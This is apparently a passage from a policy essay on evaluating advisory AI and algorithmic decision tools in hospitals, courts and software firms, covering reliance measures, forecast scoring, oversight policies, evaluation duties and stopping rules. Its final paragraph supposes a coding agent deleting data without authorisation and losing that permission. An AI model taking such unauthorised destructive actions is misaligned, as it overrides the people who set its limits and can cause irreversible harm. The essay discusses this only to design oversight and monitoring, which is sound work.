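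A sample should include cases that nobody questioned. The Home Office misses these because it collects reasons only for rejections. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that researchers can't count every missed cancer in live mammography trials, because a radiologist doesn't know about a miss unless a later scan or symptoms reveal it. Researchers can test radiologists on old images with known answers. Airport security services do something similar during normal work by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

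When nobody can run an experiment, differences between decision-makers may substitute for one. Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges more or less at random. The strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 6 of them miss court. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 miss court. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict one did, the 30 extra people released account for 12 of the 18 who missed court, a rate of 40%. The court can use that rate to check the tool's predictions for similar defendants whom the strict judge would have detained.

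The calculation fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, not just about how much danger to accept. For example, one might be harsh on drug cases and the other on violence. The calculation also doesn't cover the 10 people in every 100 whom even the lenient judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly notes that when experts always decide a certain kind of case the same way, a model trained on the outcomes has to extrapolate to those cases and may be wrong. A tool's worst errors could be in those cases and go unnoticed.

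### Measuring reliance

As the Dane County trial showed, how often people agree with a system is a poor measure of its influence. In the 500-patient example, the clinicians' final decision matched the tool's in 385 cases, or 77%, but in most of those they had agreed with it from the start.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead defines reliance as the chance that someone follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The clinicians' initial answers differed from the tool's for 190 of the 500 patients, and the clinicians switched to the tool's answer for 75 of those patients. Their reliance was therefore 39%, about half the agreement rate.

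Reliance is appropriate if people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Raees and Papangelis describe a pair of measures for this:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial mistakes that they correct when the AI is right. The clinicians had missed 70 of the patients whom the tool flagged, and the tool led them to 45, so they score 64%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of a person's correct first judgements that they keep when the AI is wrong. The clinicians had found 120 of the patients whom the tool missed and kept 90, so they score 75%.

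Both figures are needed because someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Older studies often count any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. By that definition, the clinicians over-relied on the tool in 110 cases, but they had already missed 80 of those patients before seeing its output.

When advice is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward it, as a fraction called the weight of advice. If a doctor first estimates a risk of 20%, the tool gives 60% and the doctor settles on 30%, the doctor has moved a quarter of the way. A weight of a quarter may be too much or too little, depending on how good the tool is.

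Questionnaires about trust can't replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. The research is also limited because 20 of the 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task, so an institution would learn more from studying its own staff.

### Scoring probabilities like a weather forecast

Many advisory systems give a probability, and a probability can't be right or wrong in a single case. Weather forecasters solved most of this problem long ago. They routinely compare their forecasts with the actual weather, even though they don't decide whether a farmer harvests or an airline cancels a flight.

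Weather forecasters check calibration by collecting all the days given, say, a 30% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American forecasters' rain probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. But calibration isn't enough. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

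The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasts that tell wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, but a worse score of 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

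Almost any score looks good when the event is rare. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army's weather service published tornado forecasts that were right about 97% of the time. A critic soon pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been right 98% of the time. The Brier score has the same weakness. For a condition that affects 5% of patients, a tool that gives everyone a 5% risk scores 0.0475, close to the perfect score of 0. Evaluators should therefore compare a tool's score with that baseline. A score of 0.038 would be 20% better.

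The US National Weather Service has also scored both its forecasters and the computer guidance they started from, so it could see whether the forecasters improved on the guidance. Few hospitals or courts can tell whether their staff improve on the computer advice they receive.

Weather forecasts are also easier to score because forecasters usually learn the outcome within days, and a forecast of rain doesn't prevent the rain. A hospital can use the same scoring, but the scores won't mean much until it accounts for cases where staff acted on a warning and may have prevented the predicted outcome.

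### Code and research answers

Programmers would gain nothing from an AI assistant if they had to write a first version of all their code before seeing the assistant's. A company can instead randomise which tasks allow AI, although METR found that developers now hold back tasks they don't want to do without it. For each task, the company would log the request, the model's version, the proposed change, what the programmer altered and what went into the product. It might then measure whether anyone had to repair or remove the change within 90 days.

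Selective labels affect code too, because nobody sees whether a change that a programmer rejects would have failed. But advice about code is easier to check than advice about patients or defendants, because people can run the code again. The company can try a sample of rejected changes on an isolated copy of the system. If an assistant warns that a program will crash on an empty file and the programmer fixes it, the company can still run the old version on an empty file to see whether the warning was true. Tests won't show whether code is easy to maintain, so the company would also need blind reviews like the ones METR ran.

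A research answer may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single mark for the whole answer is not very informative. A checker can instead split the answer into claims, draw some at random, and check whether each one's source exists and supports it. If 60 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 claims with no errors. To check separately for omissions, an expert lists beforehand what a good answer should include.

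An evaluator should compare the assistant's draft with the version the person finally used. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims in a firm's AI-written drafts are wrong. Staff correct 20 of them but also delete 10 true claims that they doubted. The assistant's error rate is 5%, and 30 errors reach the client. To find out whether the assistant made the reports better or worse, the firm would also have to check reports that staff wrote without it, which will contain mistakes too.

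## Which evaluation duties should apply whatever the system is called?

Exempting advisory systems from evaluation is hard to justify. If a system's output changes some decisions, its errors will change some too, so somebody should find out how often it is wrong. If the output never changes a decision, there is little reason to pay for the system. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, used this argument against the *Loomis* ruling, which approved of risk scores but upheld the sentence because the score had not affected it.

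A system can affect decisions even when it seems only to save time or confirm what someone already thinks. A defender could argue that a tool that drafts refusal letters is useful because it might save a clerk 20 minutes on a claim the clerk would have refused anyway. But some of the time saved may come from skipping work that used to catch mistakes, such as rereading the file. A score that only confirms a judge's opinion can also have an effect, because a judge who feels certain may stop looking for reasons to be lenient.

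### Cheap checks and reference works

The dilemma is less convincing for outputs that are easy to check. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Even if the program were wrong half the time, each wrong answer would waste only a few seconds. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) calls a check like this a formal verifier and gives computer-checked proofs as another example. It puts software tests in a weaker category, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

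Few advisory systems produce outputs that are this easy to check. A lawyer can look up the three cases that a research tool found, but can't discover a missing fourth case without repeating the search. People also skip checks that would take a second. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, though they could have refused each one with a single keystroke. Ease of checking is therefore a reason for lighter duties only if people do check.

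Reference works are a harder case because a drug handbook changes decisions and its errors can be hard to notice, yet no general law makes its publisher measure how often it is wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

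But a handbook gives every reader the same text, so any expert can find an error and the publisher can correct it in the next edition. The reader must also work out what the text means for a particular patient. A program that reads a patient's record and returns a dose has already done that work, and perhaps only one doctor will ever see the result. The court in *Winter* made a similar distinction between books and aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. It makes sense to test the program that calculates the dose but not a searchable handbook. A chatbot can do either job, so the duties that apply to it should depend on what its supplier sells it for and how an institution uses it.

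### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise the decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they share two flaws: people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them, and the promise of oversight makes untested tools look safe enough to adopt.

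The second flaw lets institutions describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, who had investigated badly but hadn't chosen the system. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

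Green also thinks better training can't fully solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they expect it to need frequent overrides.

Green's conclusion about the burden of proof requires only that human oversight of algorithms works in some places and fails in others, because an institution can't know which is true of its own oversight without checking. The stronger claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong given later evidence. Critical care doctors did much better than the AI's sepsis recommendations, and the bail judge in Dane County was right not to defer to the score.

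Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to publish a justification before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, given how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests. It would then run experiments, first with members of the public and later with the staff who would use the algorithm, to show that people can oversee it. It would also need a plan for monitoring the staff afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification. Green models the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

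A council vote is better suited to a police force buying facial recognition than to a hospital adding another prediction model to the many it already uses. The requirement to test a tool together with its users is easier to extend to other systems, and Green found no existing policy that required such testing before adoption.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several professional bodies have since moved towards Green's view, including the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents specialists in health data. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* reject "clinician checks output" as a sufficient safeguard, because a clinician has too little information in a single encounter. AMIA wants clinical validation, monitoring after launch, and labels that list a tool's proper and improper uses, as drug labels do. It also describes a "learning loop", in which named people look for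 declining performance, audit accuracy, manage updates and take responsibility when the model changes.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of clinicians and companies. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarise its main duties. Hospitals should get validation data from vendors, test tools on their own patients, and monitor those tools more often the closer they are to patient care. The Joint Commission had not made any of this a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues think the guidance could still influence courts when they decide what counts as reasonable care.

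The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted new policies in June 2026. It will push for yearly audits of the AI that insurers use to review treatment requests, with extra audits after significant changes. It will also work with developers and regulators on validation standards for the AI that doctors use themselves. This second commitment is vaguer, although a doctor's own tool can harm a patient just as badly.

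Konrad and colleagues offer the strictest rule. They would check each use of an AI system for a defined purpose, a way to verify outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each of the six gets a 1 if it is present and documented and a 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of them. A system with excellent accuracy but no monitoring therefore scores 0 and may not be used. When they applied a looser version to existing law, criminal justice after *Loomis* got a high rating for accountability, since the judge is clearly responsible, but low ratings for verification, monitoring, appeal and withdrawal.

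Even these proposals leave some room for the exemption. AMIA still describes decision support with a clinician in the loop as generally lower risk. Konrad and colleagues would forbid autonomous use where nobody can verify the outputs, but would allow "decision support under a named accountable human". Naming an accountable person doesn't make errors in unverifiable outputs easier to find.

### Six duties and who should bear them

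The proposals contain six duties that could apply whatever a system is called. The supplier is the company that develops or sells the system, and the deployer is the hospital, court or firm that uses it.

| Duty | What it can reveal | Who should bear it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a purpose and an error rate | Whether the tool works for the job it was sold for | Supplier | A good study for each advertised use |
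| Test locally before use | Faulty installation, or patients and cases unlike the supplier's | Deployer, with test materials from the supplier | Staff time to establish the right answers |
| Keep logs | How people respond to the output | Supplier builds them, deployer keeps them | Privacy protection and a little time per case |
| Retest, with a rule for stopping | Declining accuracy | Deployer on a schedule, supplier after each update | Repeated expert review |
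| Report serious errors | Faults that affect other customers | Deployer to supplier and regulator, supplier to all customers | Legal risk |
| Publish results | How tools compare | Supplier, and deployers that are public bodies | Loss of sales or reputation |

Vendors and customers would each prefer the other to evaluate the system. Vendors tell customers in their terms of use to check every output. The American Hospital Association has asked the government for standards that would make developers ensure the "ongoing integrity" of their tools, according to a 2026 resolution submitted to the AMA. It is sensible to give each task to whoever can do it most easily. A vendor can test a model once for 500 customers, but only the customer can find out whether its own staff notice the model's errors.

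The table does not list independent audit because an audit is a way of carrying out these duties rather than a separate measurement. For the most serious uses, someone other than the supplier or the deployer's project team should run the tests.

#### A purpose, an error rate and free expression

An error rate means little unless it is tied to a specific purpose, because AI can be good at one task and bad at a similar-looking one. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task outside the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The supplier should give separate rates for missed cases and false alarms, and compare them with how well people do unaided.

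Suppliers might object that their software's output is speech, and that a government can't make them attach an unflattering error rate to it. This objection has some force in the United States. A rule that banned a chatbot from answering medical questions until a regulator approved its answers would look a lot like censorship. Requiring an error rate in advertising for a particular use is easier to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. Suppliers could argue that an error rate is controversial because it depends on what counts as an error, so the rule should also make them disclose how they measured it.

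The law already treats personal assessments differently from general publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of a general investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser, whereas someone who advises individual clients usually does. That same year, the Court gave less free-speech protection to a false credit report that an agency had sent to five subscribers. Free-expression rights also don't prevent a court or police force from setting conditions for the tools it buys.

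#### Local testing at a small hospital

Testing can take a lot of staff time. To estimate a tool's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 100 patients who have the condition. If 7% of patients have it, as with sepsis in Michigan, the hospital must review about 1,430 charts, which would take about 240 hours at ten minutes each. A large hospital can spare that time, but Palmieri and colleagues point out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds.

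Money wouldn't solve the problem for rare conditions, because cases would accumulate too slowly. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would see about 140 sepsis cases, so it could collect the 100 needed for a test within nine months. It would see only ten cases a year of a condition that affects one patient in 200, and would need a decade to collect 100.

A small hospital should not have to prove by itself that a tool works. Palmieri and colleagues compare this with doctors, whom a state agency licenses once so that each hospital needn't test their competence from scratch. No such agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories, which the Biden administration favoured and the Trump administration opposed. Critics feared that a coalition with so many industry members would entrench the dominant vendors. A public laboratory, or groups of small hospitals that pool their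 data, would avoid some of that problem.

The small hospital would still have to check that it had installed the tool correctly. The supplier could provide 50 invented patients with known answers, and a nurse or analyst could run them through the tool in an afternoon. Such a test would have exposed the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation software. It wouldn't show whether the tool suits the hospital's own patients, so the pooled tests should include similar hospitals.

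Small public bodies need similar help. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) contrasts the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own AI governance staff, with the federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC. The smaller agency was still working out its procedures, even though its decisions can affect people's liberty. In February 2026, AMIA asked the government to fund implementation because it considers weak infrastructure and uncertain financial returns barriers to adopting AI (AMIA, 2026). An institution that can't afford even the pooled version of a test for a high-stakes tool probably lacks the money to use the tool safely.

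#### Does testing delay better tools?

Current practice also harms people, and nobody tested most of it to the standard that critics want for AI. If a new tool would save lives, more people die for every month that testing delays it. This is the most serious objection to testing before use, but its strength depends on how sure anyone is that the tool helps.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that a tool would prevent 12 serious harms a year and a 30% chance that it would cause 12 more. The hospital would use the tool for five years, and a three-month test would correctly show which of the two it does.

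| What the hospital does | Average net harms prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Adopts the tool now and never tests it | 24 |
| Tests it silently for three months, then adopts it only if it helps | 40 |
| Adopts it now, tests it in the first three months, and stops if it does harm | 41 |

With these numbers, adopting the tool without any test is better than waiting only if the hospital is more than 95% sure that the tool helps. Adopting it at once and testing it in use is slightly better than waiting, but only because the hospital is ready to stop using it. The objection therefore supports quick, staged introductions more than an exemption. Real tests are slower and sometimes wrong, and a tool that might kill someone in its first week still needs a silent trial.

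Hospitals can also test a tool first and still get its benefits. *Clinical Domain*, an online text, describes how the Cleveland Clinic validated a sepsis tool locally before expanding its use in 2025. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, the tool found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. These are the clinic's own figures, and the older tools may have been poor, but a hospital that relied on the supplier's claims would have had no comparison.

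#### Logs and professional autonomy

Most evaluation duties don't interfere with the judgement of doctors and judges, though they may see them that way. A hospital can test a tool thoroughly and leave its doctors free to ignore it. A doctor who knows that the tool misses a third of cases can better decide whether to rely on it. Under AMA policy, an explanation of how a tool works should not replace other evidence of its safety and effectiveness, such as randomised trials.

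Logging is different because it records what the professional did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists signals that a hospital might review weekly or monthly, including clusters of overrides, the time staff take to process an output, and reports of near misses. A manager could use the same records to discipline a doctor who overrode the tool too often. Staff who expected this would start agreeing with the tool, and the logs would no longer show their real judgement.

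The people who evaluate the tool should therefore hold these records, and managers should normally see only totals. An exception is hard to avoid if agencies check overrides for racial disparities, as Green proposes, because they would have to examine how people use their discretion. That seems justified when an official exercises public power over someone, as long as the agency announces the check in advance.

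#### Retesting and a rule for stopping

A tool that passed its first test can get worse as patients, equipment or crime patterns change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. Those tools are regulated, so exempt ones may well do worse. Dolin and colleagues call current monitoring manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose one statistical test for changes in the incoming data and another for declining accuracy.

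Testing the data takes little work because no one has to know the right answers. For example, an unexpected shift in patients' ages can prompt a fuller check. Testing accuracy takes more work because experts have to establish the correct outputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of clinicians who must label chest X-rays by hand.

A stopping rule states beforehand what result will lead the deployer to suspend the tool, and who will make that decision. For example, a hospital might adopt a tool with a 5% error rate, have experts check 200 random cases every quarter, and suspend the tool if they find 18 or more errors. If the error rate is still 5%, only about 1% of checks would lead to a suspension. If it has doubled to 10%, the hospital has about a 72% chance of suspending the tool after one check and about a 92% chance of doing so within two. At 15 minutes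 per case, the checks would take 50 hours a quarter.

Without a stopping rule like this, a deployer can keep finding the same problem for years. The Justice Department has repeatedly reported racial disparities in PATTERN, and prisoners still receive its ratings. Suspending a tool isn't always the right response, because people may do worse without it. A stopping rule should therefore also name what will replace the tool.

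#### Reports and publication

Random checks can miss a rare fault that does great damage. Error reports can catch it, but only if somebody notices the error and is willing to report it. Palmieri and colleagues say that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary, confidential reports to independent organisations, with identifying details removed. Pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976. A voluntary system isn't enough for deaths and serious injuries. An exempt supplier should have to report those, as a device maker does, and warn its other customers.

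Every supplier in a market should have to publish its evaluation results, because if one vendor publishes a 12% error rate and its rival publishes nothing, buyers may choose the rival. A common test would make the figures comparable. Private deployers could give local results to a regulator instead of publishing them, since a 60-bed hospital's figures would mostly reflect chance and might identify patients.

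### How to scale the duties

Applying all six duties in full to every spelling checker would be absurd. The scale below is a synthesis: it draws on the proposals above and the evidence about how people use advice, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts from the harm that a system's errors can do in a year:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that people act on × harm per error

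Nobody knows a system's error rate before evaluating it, so the decision to evaluate can't depend on that rate. The other terms can be estimated roughly in advance. The number of uses and the harm per error together give the stakes. The share of errors that people act on depends on the system's actual influence and on how easily people can check its output.

| Level | When it applies | Duties |
|---|---|---|
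| Basic | Errors do little harm, or users demonstrably catch nearly all of them | The supplier states a purpose and an error rate for each advertised use, and accepts error reports |
| Standard | Errors can do real harm, but people can usually notice and reverse it | The basic duties, plus an installation check, logs, a retest after each major change, and reports of serious errors |
| Full | Errors can do serious harm that is hard to notice or reverse | The standard duties, plus independent testing on local cases, scheduled retests with a stopping rule, and publication |

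If nobody has measured a system's influence, a regulator should assume it is high. The deployer could then earn lighter duties by showing that its staff catch the system's errors. A workflow diagram with a human reviewer in it wouldn't be enough. OMB's "principal basis" test and Article 6(3) of the AI Act also depend on what a system contributes to a decision, but neither requires that contribution to be measured before a system is exempted.

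The level should also apply to a particular use, not to a product. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) classifies clinical AI this way, by the task and the action it may take. Its five levels run from giving information to managing care autonomously. The main boundaries depend on whether the system prepares an order that it can carry out and whether a person must approve each order. Liu and Liu would reduce or withdraw a system's permissions if the conditions that justified those permissions no longer held.

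Deciding whether harm is "little", "real" or "serious" takes judgement, and suppliers will argue for the lower level. Aviation authorities handle a similar problem by rating the worst effect a failure could plausibly have. Liu and Liu say someone independent still has to test whether different people would classify the same system alike, and the harm levels here need the same test.

### Three tools on the scale

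A drug-interaction checker warns a doctor who prescribes two medicines that are dangerous together. The doctor can check a warning by looking up the pair in a minute or two, but has no reason to look anything up when no warning appears. A missed interaction can kill, so at least the standard evaluation duties should apply to the checker, with particular attention to the interactions it misses.

The test doesn't have to be expensive. The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that rates hospitals, has them enter dangerous prescriptions for invented patients and counts how many their software flags. David Classen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, and that hospitals using the same vendor's system got quite different results. Local settings evidently matter, so the hospital should repeat the test when it changes its settings or the supplier updates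 the drug list. It should also count false alarms. If the results are bad, the hospital should repair the faulty rules rather than switch off the whole checker and lose the warnings that work.

A recidivism score needs the full set of duties. An error can put someone in prison or release someone dangerous, and the judge can't check the prediction when deciding. The state agency that adopts the score should arrange an independent test on local records before judges see it, and publish the results by risk level and by group. The supplier should have to disclose the formula, or at least give the testers access to it. California already requires repeated validation of pretrial tools, so the main new duty would be to set a rule for when to stop using a score. For example, the agency might suspend a score if the actual reoffending rate in any risk category differed from the predicted rate by more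 than ten percentage points, after allowing for chance.

A $200,000 study is a modest expense for a decision of this kind. Keeping five people in a US federal prison for a year costs more, at over $40,000 each. Judges would remain free to reject the score and to weigh mercy or blame, which it doesn't measure.

The level of duty for a coding assistant depends on its use. For someone writing a program to sort holiday photos, the basic duties are enough. The supplier would publish how often the assistant's changes fail on ordinary tasks, including failures that tests don't catch, such as security flaws. It would update the figure with each new model, which is not a great burden for companies that already run many benchmarks before a release. The user would have no duties.

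A firm that uses the same assistant on payroll software should meet the standard duties. It should log which changes came from the assistant, review a random sample of those that passed the tests, and tell the supplier about serious failures. Code for a medical device should meet the rules for that device, whether the assistant or a person wrote it.

The level of evaluation should rise again when the assistant starts to act without approval. The firm should test an agent on an isolated copy before letting it delete anything in a live database. Each kind of action would have a suitable stopping rule. For instance, after one unauthorised deletion, the agent would lose permission to delete anything but could still propose edits for a programmer to review.
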